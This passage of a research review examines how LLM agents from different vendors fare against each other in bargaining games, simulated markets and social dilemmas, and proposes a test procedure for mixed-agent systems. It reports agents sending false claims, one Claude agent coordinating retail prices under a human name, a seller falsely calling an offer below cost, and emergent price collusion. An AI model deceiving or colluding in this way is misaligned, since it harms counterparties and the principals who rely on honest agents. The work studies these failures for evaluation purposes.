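Separating the effect of vendor from the effect of ability requires testing more models. One set of groups should mix models of similar ability from different vendors, and another should mix a strong and a weak model from the same vendor. If the gap appears only when ability differs, a company that runs its agents on an older, weaker model would be at risk of lower payoffs even among agents from its own vendor. If models of similar ability from different vendors also show a gap, upgrading to a stronger model wouldn't be enough to protect the company.

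## Unequal results in bargaining and simulated markets

To separate the effect of a model's vendor from the effect of its ability, Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, varied one at a time in a bargaining game. They matched the strongest models of three vendors against one another, and separately matched a strong OpenAI model against a weaker one. The agents wrote to each other freely, but they also made formal offers, which bound the sender once the other side accepted. An agent therefore didn't have to trust an offer the way it would have to trust a non-binding announcement.

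### Haggling over a supply contract

A seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. The two take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for at most ten rounds, and earn nothing if they never agree. Demand has a standard deviation of 10 and an average of either 80 or 40 units, with equal probability. Only the buyer knows which average applies.

Each unit earns the pair 30 if it sells and loses them 30 if it doesn't, so they should order up to the point where one more unit is as likely to sell as not. That is 80 units when demand is high, for an expected joint profit of about 2,160, and 40 units when it is low, for about 960. The payment affects only how they split the profit.

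A buyer with high demand has a reason to say that demand is low, because a seller who believed it would accept a smaller payment. The claim alone doesn't reduce the joint profit, but acting on it by ordering 40 units when demand is high cuts that profit from about 2,160 to 1,200. The seller can therefore learn more from the quantity a buyer asks for than from what the buyer says about demand. Liang and Xu coded the agents' reasoning and found that high-demand buyers tried to pass as low-demand ones in about 14% of their turns.

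Delay also reduces the value of a deal. Each agent has a discount factor, which both agents know. For an agent with a factor of 0.9, a deal struck one round later is worth 90% as much, and for one with a factor of 0.4, it is worth 40% as much, so the more patient agent loses less by refusing an offer.

Suppose both sides knew the demand and could bargain forever. Whoever proposes should then offer the other side what it would get by refusing and making the next proposal. If the buyer keeps a share x when it proposes and the seller keeps y when it proposes, then x = 1 − δ<sub>S</sub>y and y = 1 − δ<sub>B</sub>x, where δ<sub>B</sub> and δ<sub>S</sub> are their discount factors. Solving for x gives (1 − δ<sub>S</sub>)/(1 − δ<sub>B</sub>δ<sub>S</sub>). A proposing buyer with a factor of 0.9 facing a seller with 0.4 would keep 0.6/0.64, or 94%. With the factors swapped, it would keep 16%.

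Liang and Xu compare LLM agents' bargaining results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium that accounts for the seller's uncertainty about demand. In this equilibrium, each side makes its best choice given its beliefs and updates them based on the other side's actions. The buyer gets about 91% of the profit when it is the patient side and about 13% when the seller is. When LLM agents bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer got 71% and 40% in those two cases, a much more even split than the theory predicts.

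### Three vendors at the same table

Liang and Xu had nine models bargain with copies of themselves. On average, the buyer took 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's Gemini models and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Because the same model played both buyer and seller, these averages show which role a vendor's models favor, but not which vendor's models would win against another's. The buyer's share varied widely among the Qwen models, from 53% for the weakest to 91% for the strongest.

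They matched the three vendors' strongest models against each other as both buyer and seller, with 240 negotiations for each arrangement. The table gives the buyer's share of the profit, including when each model negotiated with a copy of itself.

| Buyer | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini-3-Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 54.3% | 53.9% | 79.0% |
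| Qwen3-Max | 59.1% | 61.2% | 91.4% |

(The 59.1% comes from subtracting the 7.3-point difference that Liang and Xu report between the two GPT–Qwen arrangements from 66.4%.)

If each model buys as often as it sells, Gemini gets 56% of the profit against GPT and 59% against Qwen, while GPT gets 54% against Qwen. Any model gets 50% on this measure against a copy of itself. Even after allowing for the few percent of profit that mixed pairs failed to create, one model in each pair earns more than it would against a copy of itself and the other earns less, which meets the definition of exploitation.

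A company that uses a Qwen agent only to sell, however, would benefit from meeting Gemini, because a Qwen seller keeps 21% against a Gemini buyer but only 9% against a Qwen buyer. The Qwen buyer loses from mixing, since its share falls from 91% against a Qwen seller to about 60% against a Gemini seller.

Liang and Xu describe Gemini as the strongest model in mixed pairs, partly because it averaged 67% as a buyer, more than the other two models. But that average includes negotiations with Qwen, by far the most generous seller, and a Qwen buyer never faces a Qwen seller in a mixed pair. Against each of the three sellers, Qwen took a larger share as a buyer than Gemini did, though its lead against GPT sellers is only 5 points and may be noise. Qwen is a weak seller, but nothing here suggests that it is a weak buyer.

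Liang and Xu associate three habits with these results: how firmly a model anchors (opens with an extreme offer to pull the final price its way), how readily it concedes, and how explicitly it reasons about patience. Gemini's first offers claimed 82% to 92% of the profit. GPT wrote about fair splits and covering costs. Qwen, when selling, mostly answered with a modest mark-up on its cost. That alone could explain its poor results, since a seller who starts near cost has little left to concede. Liang and Xu describe these habits, but their experiment can't show whether training data, fine-tuning or something else produced them.

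They also reran the same-model negotiations without text, so that agents could only make, accept and reject numerical offers. The three vendors kept the same order. The buyer's share showed no detectable change for five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max. Some of the others did change. The average GPT-5-mini buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, and two of the Gemini models became more favorable to sellers. Still, the results suggest that vendors did not differ mainly in how their models read each other's messages, since removing the messages should then have removed most of the difference.

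### Ability and patience

Ability mattered about as much as vendor. GPT-5-mini got 35.2% when buying from the stronger GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.2 got 52.3% when buying from GPT-5-mini. Across both roles, GPT-5.2 averaged 59%, the same as Gemini's share against Qwen. This was partly because GPT-5.2 held out longer, with negotiations lasting 2.46 rounds on average when it was the seller and 2.03 when GPT-5-mini was.

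The discount factors, which the agents learn from their prompts, had a larger effect than either. In the mixed-vendor pairs, the buyer's share was 80.6% with a patient buyer and an impatient seller, and 46.1% with an impatient buyer and a patient seller. Swapping the two vendors' roles changed the buyer's share by only 7 to 18 points.

Liang and Xu call patience the strongest single driver of how agents split the profit, attributing 90% of the explained variance to it. But the four factors in their calculation, which don't include the vendor, together explain only 15% of the variation in the buyer's share. In the same-model negotiations, the buyer's average share ranged from 38% to 91% between models, but only from 40% to 71% between the two most lopsided patience settings, so the choice of model could well have mattered more than patience.

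Some agents lost money through mistakes. In negotiations between copies of GPT-4o-mini, 36% ended in a contract that one side should have expected to lose money on, although the prompt told both agents to reject such contracts. The figure was 20% for Qwen2.5-14B and zero for the three strongest models. In about four fifths of these contracts, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn by reselling the goods.

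### Two Claude models and a broken bike

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) compares a stronger and a weaker model from one vendor in trades of real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings and haggled on the company's Slack without consulting the people they represented.

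Anthropic ran four of these markets in parallel. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and less capable model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods in person.

The same item often sold in several markets, so the researchers could compare its prices. Across 161 such items, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were about 13% and 12% of the mean price, $20.05. In the most striking case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku.

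People represented by Haiku don't seem to have noticed the disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and Haiku's deals averaged 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. This is weak evidence, though, because deals that were unfair in opposite directions could also average out near the middle.

The better evidence comes from 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other. Seventeen preferred what they got with Opus, and 11 preferred what they got with Haiku. If nobody could tell the difference, a split at least this uneven would still happen about a third of the time, so the survey results are consistent with people noticing the difference slightly or not at all.

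The results include no all-Haiku market to serve as a baseline. Price differences of this kind would cancel out in such a market, because a Haiku buyer would keep every dollar that a Haiku seller failed to get. It is less clear whether Haiku agents would also complete fewer deals among themselves.

Instructions about bargaining style had little effect. Employees who asked for aggressive bargaining sold their items for about $6 more, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set, and aggressive buyers paid no less than others. People chose their own instructions, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison between models. It also doesn't conflict with the large effect of patience in Liang and Xu's prompts, because those prompts told agents exactly how much they would lose by delaying, which is much more specific than "negotiate hard."

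### When agents know each other's limits

Two copies of the same model can also get very unequal results if the rules favor one of them. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had a buyer and a seller alternate price offers for a single item, and the last message could only accept or reject. In one version, each agent knew exactly what the item was worth to the other. With two messages in all, a GPT-5.1 seller took 97.3% of the gains when it made the only offer and 0.4% when it had to answer one. With six messages, it took 74.5% when it started and 32.6% when it didn't. Even with six messages, a Grok 4.7 seller took 98.7% when it started and 17.4% when it didn't.

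The study's main question was whether agents do better when a market's designer reveals more about everyone's position. One test was an auction in which three buyers and three sellers each submit one price without talking. The highest bid is paired with the lowest asking price, the second-highest bid with the second-lowest, and so on. A pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. Trading ends at the first pair whose bid is too low.

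More information can prevent trades in such an auction. Suppose an item is worth 80 to a buyer and costs a seller 40. If neither knows the other's figure, the buyer might bid 70 and the seller might ask 50, so they trade at 60. If both figures are public, each might try to get most of the 40 they could gain by trading. The buyer might then bid 45 and the seller might ask 75, and they don't trade because the bid is below the ask.

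In auctions among copies of one model, nine of the ten models did worse (all but Gemini 3.7 Flash) when the agents learned the exact values and costs instead of only their ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 94.6% of the possible gains to 64.1%.

A designer who had tested only Gemini agents would therefore have chosen full information, which would have been a mistake in a mixed market. Erdogan and colleagues paired one model as buyer with another as seller, using GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.3. All six pairings, including the three with Gemini, lost between 4.9 and 14.6 points under full information. One possible reason is that Gemini was the only model whose buyers didn't bid further below their values when they learned more, while its sellers asked for more, as every model's did. Gemini's sellers could still trade with Gemini's buyers, but would miss deals with other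 models' buyers, who were bidding less.

Same-model results were a better guide to mixed-model results when two agents bartered goods in conversation. Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 each did better with exact information when trading with copies of themselves. When they traded with each other, they gained 11 to 24 points from it, depending on the type of market.

These mixed pairings vary both vendor and ability, because the four models aren't equally strong. The results average over both roles and measure the pair's joint performance, so they don't show which model did better.

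### What competing agents wrote to each other

An agent can lose out by believing false claims, and agents running some simulated businesses made many of them. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied 2,583 emails from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation maintained by the company Andon Labs. Usually, four agents each run a vending-machine business at the same location for a simulated year, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. They compete for the same customers but can send one another emails, money or stock. Their instructions are to run a profitable business, with no mention of honesty or collusion.

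Li and colleagues call an email misaligned if it makes a false factual claim, manipulates or threatens the reader, or tries to coordinate retail prices or otherwise limit competition for customers. An email counts whether or not its sender acts on it, but offers to pool orders to meet a supplier's minimum are excluded. In one typical case of explicit collusion, Claude Opus 4.6 emailed Gemini 3 Pro under a human name, said it had already been discussing prices with two other operators, and suggested $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water.

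To count such emails, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 sort all the emails without being told which models had written them, then used ordinary code to check factual claims against the simulation's records. This flagged 12.6% of the emails. About 65% of the flagged emails contained false claims, and about 21% involved collusion.

The true rate may be higher. One of the researchers labelled 50 emails by hand, and the AI judge gave 46 of them the same label. The published error rates imply that the researcher labelled only seven of the 50 as misaligned, and that the judge flagged four of those seven.

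Many of the false claims were probably bookkeeping errors rather than lies, though they could still mislead an agent that believed them. Most were about past payments or deliveries, such as having already sent money. An agent could check any payment in its bank records, and in 73% of the false payment claims it had looked at those records within the previous simulated day. The judge also read summaries of the agents' reasoning and found explicit intent to mislead behind none of 131 emails with false claims, compared with 33 of the 87 other flagged emails it examined. Those summaries leave things out, so some of the false claims may still have been deliberate.

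The emails also contained 525 promises of money or goods that Li and colleagues could check. The agents carried out 57% of those in misaligned emails and 31.5% of those in neutral ones, or about 34% overall. Some of the promises may have been offers that the other side never took up, so the 66% that weren't carried out can't be compared directly with the roughly 49% of announcements that agents broke in Shi and colleagues' same-model games.

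The simulation mixed models of different abilities from different vendors. On average, 15% of emails from Anthropic's models were misaligned, compared with 12% for Google's and 11% for OpenAI's. Individual models varied more, from 3.5% to 38.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also served as the judge, had the highest rate. A buyer would therefore learn little about an agent's honesty from its vendor alone.

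Stronger models didn't single out weaker ones. Li and colleagues ranked the models by how much profit each made when running the business without competitors, and found that the difference in rank between sender and reader had almost no effect on whether an email was misaligned. The reader's own conduct had more effect, with an agent's odds of sending a misaligned email 65% higher if the reader had recently sent it one.

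These tests show who misled whom, but not which models lost money by believing what they read. Profits don't show this either, because models with competitors had to share customers and would have earned less even if every email had been true. The 12 models that ran the business both ways averaged profits of $3,076 alone and $1,447 with competitors, and the strongest models' profits fell the most.

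### Bluffing without words

In *Cattle Trade*, Müller and Müller (2026) tested agents in a card game where players bluff with money instead of messages. Four players bid for animal cards and try to complete sets of four. A player's score is the total value of its sets multiplied by the number of sets, so three sets with a combined value of 1,250 score more (3,750) than two with a combined value of 1,800 (3,600).

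A player can also challenge an opponent who holds the same kind of animal by offering money cards face down. The opponent sees the number of cards but not their values, and some are worth nothing, so three cards could be worth 150 coins or zero. An opponent who accepts a worthless offer gives up its animal for free, but any positive counteroffer defeats the bluff.

Müller and Müller ran games with six models from four vendors and added Claude Sonnet 4.5 in fewer games. They gave every model the same instruction to play optimally. Across 98 of the games, Gemini 3 Flash won 73% of those it played, whereas an average player would win 25%. The lowest-ranked model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was from the same vendor.

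Three simple programs with no language model also took part, and two of them ranked above most of the LLMs. The better one tracked the cards and money that everyone had revealed, which the LLMs could also have done. Weak LLMs often lost by bidding money they didn't have, raising their own bids, or starting a challenge when they had no money. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano overpaid the least when they won a contested challenge, but both finished in the bottom half.

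### Which gaps depend on how agents read messages

A bargaining agent can refuse any offer it can see is bad, unlike a diner who has already ordered the cheap dish because of a false promise. A counterpart's messages can therefore hurt the agent only by changing what it thinks it could get or what it thinks the deal is worth. Claims the agent can check do little harm. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' barter negotiations, a GPT-5.1 agent called its counteroffer "more balanced" while raising its own share of the gains from 27% to 93%. The other agent, also GPT-5.1, knew both sides' values and objected, and they reached a more even deal.

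Claims that the reader can't check are harder to deal with. A Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 turned down an offer of 25 from a GPT-5.1 buyer and wrote that the offer was below cost, although it had calculated a profit of 2.6 in its private reasoning. The buyer, whose own value was 26.6, then reasoned that the cost was probably a little over 25 and raised its offer to 26. The seller rejected that too, so both agents ended up with nothing. At 26, the seller would have gained 3.6 and the buyer 0.6. Erdogan and colleagues caution that the example doesn't prove that the claim persuaded the buyer to raise its offer, or that the seller meant to deceive it.

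Anchoring and concessions explain more of the measured gaps in bargaining than the wording of messages does. The best evidence is that the differences between vendors in Liang and Xu's study remained when all text was removed. Project Deal had no such test, but one of its examples suggests the same thing. Opus listed a lab-grown ruby at $60 and let interested buyers bid it up to $65, while Haiku listed the same ruby at $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35. The asking prices accounted for $20 of the $30 difference in the final price.

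In *Cattle Trade*, skill is the more plausible explanation for the unequal results, because a program that could not read or write text beat most of the models.

Qwen's results as a seller resemble Llama's in the Diner's Dilemma. A Qwen seller concedes most of the profit to any buyer, including one that runs on another vendor's model. Liang and Xu have shown that Qwen's concessions don't depend on messages. Shi and colleagues didn't test whether the same is true of Llama.

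## What repetition, reputation, verification and contracts change

Whether a remedy helps an agent that keeps losing depends on why it loses. If Llama agents order the cheap dish because they believe false announcements, correcting their beliefs might be enough. But if they order it whatever they hear, better information won't help, and the remedy has to change what the other diners gain by ordering the expensive dish or what the diners can do.

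### Playing again

Repetition doesn't change the payoffs in each round, but it gives every choice consequences in later rounds. The threat of losing the others' cooperation can keep a selfish diner ordering the cheap meal if it expects at least 3.8 more rounds. If another round follows each one with probability δ, the expected number of further rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so δ must be at least about 0.79.

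The threat also has to be real, and Llama agents often didn't carry it out. In Shi and colleagues' Diner's Dilemma, the largest average payoff gap was 4.49 per round, in favour of a lone GPT agent that announced after four Llama agents. The gap must have lasted for nearly all ten rounds, because it can't exceed 5 in any round, and just two rounds without it would have limited the average to 4.00.

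The Llama agents would have lost nothing by retaliating. When one agent orders the expensive meal, the four that order the cheap one earn 1.80 each. If all four had switched, they would have earned 2.00 each and the GPT agent would have dropped from 6.80 to 2.00. If only one switches, it adds 1.2 to every diner's bill, which hurts the three that are still cooperating as well as the defector, whereas retaliation in a two-player game would hurt only the defector.

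### What the trust scores measured

After each round, the agents gave one another trust scores, which could change only the agents' beliefs. Shi and colleagues write that in groups that mixed Claude and GPT, trust rose from about 1.3 to about 4.0 as announcements became truthful.

As with the deception rates, the detailed results don't fit the example of a lone Claude agent among GPT agents. When that agent announced first, its trust in the others averaged 1.28 in the first five rounds and only 2.17 in the last five. A lone GPT agent among Claude agents fits better, since the Claude agents' trust in it rose from 2.76 to 4.06. Agents in both groups earned about 2.00 each, so the extra trust didn't raise anyone's earnings. The trust scores reflected how candid the agents were, and the candid agents still ordered the expensive dish.

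In groups with a Llama majority, the scores were misleading. The table shows average trust in the first five and last five rounds when the lone agent announced last.

| Lone agent among four Llama agents | Llama agents' trust in it | Its trust in them | It earns | They earn (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2.59, then 3.76 | 1.52, then 1.71 | 6.31 | 1.82 |
| Claude | 2.90, then 4.19 | 1.15, then 1.71 | 5.54 | 1.98 |

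The Llama agents increasingly trusted a diner who was profiting at their expense. That diner rated them as probably lying, even though they ordered the cheap dish in more than 80% of rounds. An owner who used these ratings to choose its agent's partners would reject the Llama agents, who were by far the most profitable partners.

### A fine for breaking a promise

A fine on broken promises changes the payoffs directly. Suppose the restaurant fines any diner who announces "cheap" and then orders the expensive meal. A diner gains 3.8 by breaking the promise, whatever the others order, so any fine above 3.8 makes keeping it the better choice. If the restaurant catches only half of the broken promises, the fine has to exceed 7.6.

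An announcement of "cheap" would now be believable, but a diner can also avoid the fine by announcing "expensive". Let m be the number of other diners who order expensive:

| Announcement | Order | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Cheap | 3 − 1.2m |
| Cheap | Expensive | 6.8 − 1.2m − fine |
| Expensive | Expensive | 6.8 − 1.2m |

An agent that announces the expensive dish and orders it earns 3.8 more than one that announces the cheap dish and orders that. The only reason left to promise the cheap dish is that it might persuade others to order it too. The fifth speaker can't persuade anyone, because the other four have already committed themselves or declined to, so a selfish fifth speaker announces "expensive". The fourth speaker can foresee this and does the same, and so on back to the first. All five tell the truth and earn 2.00, roughly what the all-Claude groups earned without a fine.

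If the fine covered every broken announcement, it would punish the most successful group. All-Llama groups earned 2.99 per agent while breaking 98.4% of their announcements, nearly always by announcing "expensive" and ordering cheap. At 3.8 per break, each agent would pay about 3.74 per round and end up with −0.75. The Llama agents could avoid the fine by announcing "cheap" or by ordering expensive, but ordering expensive would end the cooperation the fine was meant to protect.

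A better rule would enforce conditional promises, such as "I will order cheap if all five of us promise to". The fifth speaker then chooses between 3.00 for everyone and 2.00 for everyone, so it has a reason to join.

The diners could also ignore announcements and charge for expensive orders. Each expensive order adds 1.2 to every other diner's bill. If whoever places it must compensate the other four, they pay 4.8 in compensation for a gain of only 3.8. Ordering cheaply becomes the dominant strategy, so it no longer matters how the diners read each other's messages.

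### Contracts, mediators and reputation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agreements of this kind on groups of different models. The agents played four social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma in which each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other player earns 0.

A contract moves payoffs between the players depending on what they do. If a lone defector must pay the other player 2, the defector's payoff falls from 3 to 1 and the cooperator's rises from 0 to 2, so cooperating now earns more whatever the other player does. Each agent proposed a contract, all of them voted on the proposals, and the winning contract took effect only if every agent then accepted it.

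With a mediator, players can also let a third party choose for them. One useful mediator cooperates on behalf of both players if both delegate, and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If one player has delegated, the other earns 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by staying out. The mediator's whole plan is public, so the players have to trust the mediator but not each other. Here too, the agents proposed the plans and voted on them.

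With plain repetition, an agent kept the same partner and saw the last three rounds they had played together. With reputation, it met a new partner every round and could see how that partner had recently behaved. In a fuller version of reputation, it could also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, which helps distinguish an unprovoked defection from a justified punishment.

Tewolde and colleagues tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points and ran every combination three times, including copies of the same model playing each other. In the table, 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

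| Mechanism | What it changes | Average | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.07 | 0.14 (GPT-5.2) | −0.13 (GPT-4o) |
| Repetition | Later consequences | 0.59 | 0.65 (Gemini, no reasoning) | 0.50 (GPT-4o) |
| Reputation | Beliefs and later consequences | 0.32 | 0.40 (Qwen) | 0.20 (Gemini, no reasoning) |
| Reputation, fuller record | Beliefs and later consequences | 0.23 | 0.32 (Qwen) | 0.09 (Gemini, no reasoning) |
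| Mediator | Available actions | 0.70 | 0.87 (Gemini, reasoning) | 0.24 (GPT-4o) |
| Contract | Payoffs | 0.80 | 1.14 (Gemini, no reasoning) | 0.45 (GPT-4o) |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, the fuller form of reputation, mediators and contracts can each support full cooperation among rational players. For repetition and reputation, this requires a high enough chance of further rounds. Under all four, it is also an equilibrium for every player to defect, so the theory doesn't predict which outcome the agents will reach.

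Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed from round to round, even though the agents could see each new partner's record. This is a problem for open markets, where an agent may rarely meet the same counterpart twice. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record at all, so a good reputation did little to help an agent. Longer histories made matters worse, perhaps because the models handled them poorly.

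Contracts produced the highest average but also the widest difference between models. The best model outscored the worst by 0.69 under contracts and by 0.15 under repetition. Gemini without reasoning scored above 1, which means it earned more than it would have if everyone had cooperated, so some of its gains came from other agents. Claude averaged only 0.56 under contracts, compared with 0.86 under mediators. Its contract scores varied so much between games that the exact figure is unreliable, but Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in this setting. An agent that is bad at reading promises may also be bad at reading contracts.

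They also simulated owners gradually moving to whichever models earned more. Average scores fell to 0.02 with no mechanism but rose to 0.99 or higher under repetition, mediators and contracts. An owner who can't switch models may not share in that gain. In the population that emerged under mediators, a GPT-4o agent would have scored 0.25.

These are the best results on remedies in mixed groups, but the agents made no announcements before acting. The experiment therefore can't show whether any of the mechanisms would make a model do what it said it would do, or stop another model from relying too much on what it said. The averages also pool mixed and same-model groups, which hides how much each model gained or lost from mixing.

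### Checking what agents claim

Verification gives the reader evidence and, if lying carries a penalty, makes lies less profitable. The option to verify can also tell the reader something about claims nobody checks. Suppose every used car has an inspection grade that its seller can show for free. Sellers with the top grade will show it. Buyers then infer that a hidden grade is below the top, so sellers with the second-best grade show theirs too, and so on until only those with the worst grade have a reason to hide it. The argument fails if showing the grade is expensive or some cars were never inspected, because silence could then have an innocent explanation.

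In Mahmud and colleagues' tournaments, the sender pays for each fact it claims, plus a penalty if a fully reliable check contradicts the claim. The reader has a limited budget for checks. The settings are recruitment, insurance claims and used-car listings. In the insurance example, the sender reports a lab test, which the insurer can check, but leaves out the patient's risk factors and emphasises the symptoms instead. The insurer's agent detects the omission, wrongly treats it as a sign of more severe complaints, and assesses the claim too favourably.

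The tournaments paired different models as sender and reader. Senders shifted between inventing facts, exaggerating and leaving things out depending on how much the reader could check, so checking one kind of claim may lead them to deceive in another way. Results also depended heavily on the opponent, and the models had no consistent order of strength. Model A might beat B, and B might beat C, while C beats A. A buyer therefore can't rely on one ranking to choose a model that will do well against a supplier's agent.

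Readers improved when Mahmud and colleagues summarised successful play from earlier tournaments as advice and added it to the prompt. This is one of the few remedies available to a company that doesn't control the system, because it can do this for its own agent without anyone else's consent.

A different approach is to make agents state their reasons in a form that software can check. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) describes a protocol in which a trading agent proposes a trade with a short explanation and up to four structured claims, for example that the risk is within the limit. A risk manager audits some proposals by checking a random selection of their claims. It rejects proposals that fail the audit and borderline proposals that have no checkable claims.

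If the trader gains V from an undetected lie and loses L from a detected one, lying is no longer profitable once the chance of detection, p, reaches V/(V + L), ignoring the cost of writing the explanation. For example, if the risk manager checks one of the four claims at random and one is false, it detects the lie a quarter of the time, so the penalty must be at least three times the gain. Spot checks can therefore replace full verification if the penalties are large and somebody can collect them.

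The experiment is weak evidence that this works between agents. Approvals of borderline trades fell sharply when the trader sent no structured claims, but the risk manager's rules required it to reject any proposal without them. The borderline trades were all within the limits, so the trader had no violation to hide. Across the full set of trades, bad approvals stayed rare at every audit intensity, so it is hard to tell whether audits deterred lying. Both agents ran on GPT-4.1, so the experiment didn't test agents built on different models.

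Verification is also less useful for announcements than for claims about facts. An insurer can check a lab result before it pays, but nobody can check "I will order cheap" until the diner has ordered. Before that, a reader can only look at the sender's record or rely on software that carries out the announced action automatically.

### When talking helps, and one unreliable speaker

An agent's record is useful only if its past behaviour predicts its future behaviour, and exchanging messages may make agents more predictable. In experiments with pairs of small models, Lorè and colleagues found that agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages, but only 18.9% of the time when each side sent one sentence before every round. For Qwen 2.5, the rate fell from 94% to 11%, so without messages, a partner that expected it to repeat its last action would nearly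 always have been wrong.

Messages also raised average payoffs in every game, by 0.4 to 1.0 per agent per round. But their effect on how often agents changed actions varied greatly by model. Falcon 3 changed its action only 8 percentage points less often with messages. In five of the 96 comparisons, most of them framed as social or team situations, messages made agents less steady. Lorè and colleagues report results for each model separately and none for mixed pairs.

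*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) included a speaker that never kept its word, whereas all the speakers in the previous study were free to keep theirs. Four agents, each on a different vendor's model, played a stag hunt for five rounds and could each send one word before acting. An agent that hunted hare always earned 3. One that hunted stag earned 10 if all four did so and nothing otherwise. Without such a speaker, all four hunted stag in 77% of rounds.

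The researchers then made one agent, chosen at random, say "stag" but hunt hare every time. Under the rules, this reduced the group's success rate to zero. The other three agents hunted stag 98% of the time in the first round, 43% in the second and 38% in the last. Mixtral and DeepSeek agents switched permanently to hare in every trial, while Qwen agents did so in 2 of 15 trials and Llama-3.3 agents in 3 of 13.

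The two models that switched averaged 2.42 per round, and the persistent ones averaged 0.45. An agent that hunts stag once and hare four times averages 2.40, so the models that switched did about as well as any agent could after believing the first message. No one gained from the persistent models' losses, because hunting hare yields 3 whatever the others do, although El Mir and colleagues call those models exploited.

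It is less clear why they persisted. Models that switched mentioned the betrayal in their written reasoning in around 90% of cases. The persistent models mentioned it in about 20% and wrote mostly about the benefits of coordinating. A prompt that points out the betrayal might help if those models overlook it, but not if they notice it and hunt stag anyway.

An agent's response to betrayal may also change with the size of its group. GPT-4o switched for good in all 27 of its trials in groups of four, but in only 10 of 27 in groups of five or six. A company that tested it only in groups of four would have misjudged its behavior in the larger groups, and vice versa.

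Telling agents that they couldn't see everyone's messages reduced cooperation almost as much as the liar did. When agents were told that they heard only from their two neighbours, all four hunted stag in 5% of rounds. When the same restriction applied but the prompt didn't mention it, all four did so in every round. El Mir and colleagues attribute the difference to suspicion about the unseen messages. Suspicion can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt that didn't mention the restriction also left out the number of players, and it raised the success rate from 70% to 100% even when everyone could see every message.

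A fine or a contract wouldn't have stopped the lying agent, because it was following a script regardless of payoffs. It would already have earned more by hunting stag with the others. A faulty or hijacked agent could behave the same way. The system's owner would have to remove such an agent or redesign the task so that three honest hunters are enough.

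## How to test a mixed system before it is used

An owner can remove a faulty agent or redesign a task more cheaply before the system handles real orders, but testing each model separately may not reveal problems that appear when models are mixed. When each model played only with copies of itself in Shi and colleagues' Diner's Dilemma, Llama earned more than GPT or Claude, so a company that relied on those results would choose Llama. At a table with four Claude agents, the company's Llama agent would earn 0.02 per round, while a GPT or Claude agent in the same seat would earn 2.00.

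The company can't calculate the results of a mixed group from those of same-model groups either. If Llama and Claude agents kept the habits they have among their own copies, the Llama agent would always order cheap and earn −1.80, while each Claude agent would earn 3.20. The measured payoffs were 0.02 and 2.62, so the calculation correctly predicts that the Llama agent earns less but overstates the gap. In Weakest Link, it would also miss a change in behaviour. No agent in an all-GPT group ever earned more than 3.00, so the lowest effort there never exceeded 3. Yet a lone GPT agent among four Claude agents earned 3.79 on average, so its own effort must have averaged at least 3.79.

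Testing the safety of each agent separately can miss failures that arise in a group. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated 15 ways in which a group of agents can fail even if each agent does its own job competently. In one simulation, sellers drifted towards high prices even though they had no channel for coordinating. Warning agents not to collude was often not enough when collusion was profitable and nothing in the environment prevented it. Huang and colleagues conclude that safeguards on individual agents alone can't prevent such failures.

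### A test procedure

Suppose a system has five seats and its owner expects to meet agents running on three models. The test can use the system's real task or a game with the same conflict of interest. Either way, the owner should keep the instructions fixed while changing who plays:

1. Run each model in a group with four copies of itself, to get its same-model baseline.
2. Place one agent of each model among four of each other model. Three models make six such groups, because each model in a pair takes a turn as the minority.
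3. Try groups split two to three, and groups that contain all three models.
4. Rotate the speaking order, so that each model speaks early in some trials and late in others.
5. Repeat every group without messages.
6. Record what each agent earns in each trial, not just the average for each model.

Shi and colleagues did the first two steps and part of the next two. They never put all three models in one group. Their lone agents spoke first or last, but their pairs spoke second and fourth, so if a pair does better than a lone agent, the reason could be the number of agents or their speaking positions. Rotating the speaking positions avoids this problem without adding trials. In 20 trials, a lone agent can speak from each of the five positions four times.

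Step 5 shows how much of a gap depends on messages, and therefore how much clearer messages or better checks on them could help.

### What to measure

The table gives the main measures for the group in which one Llama agent announced first and four Claude agents followed.

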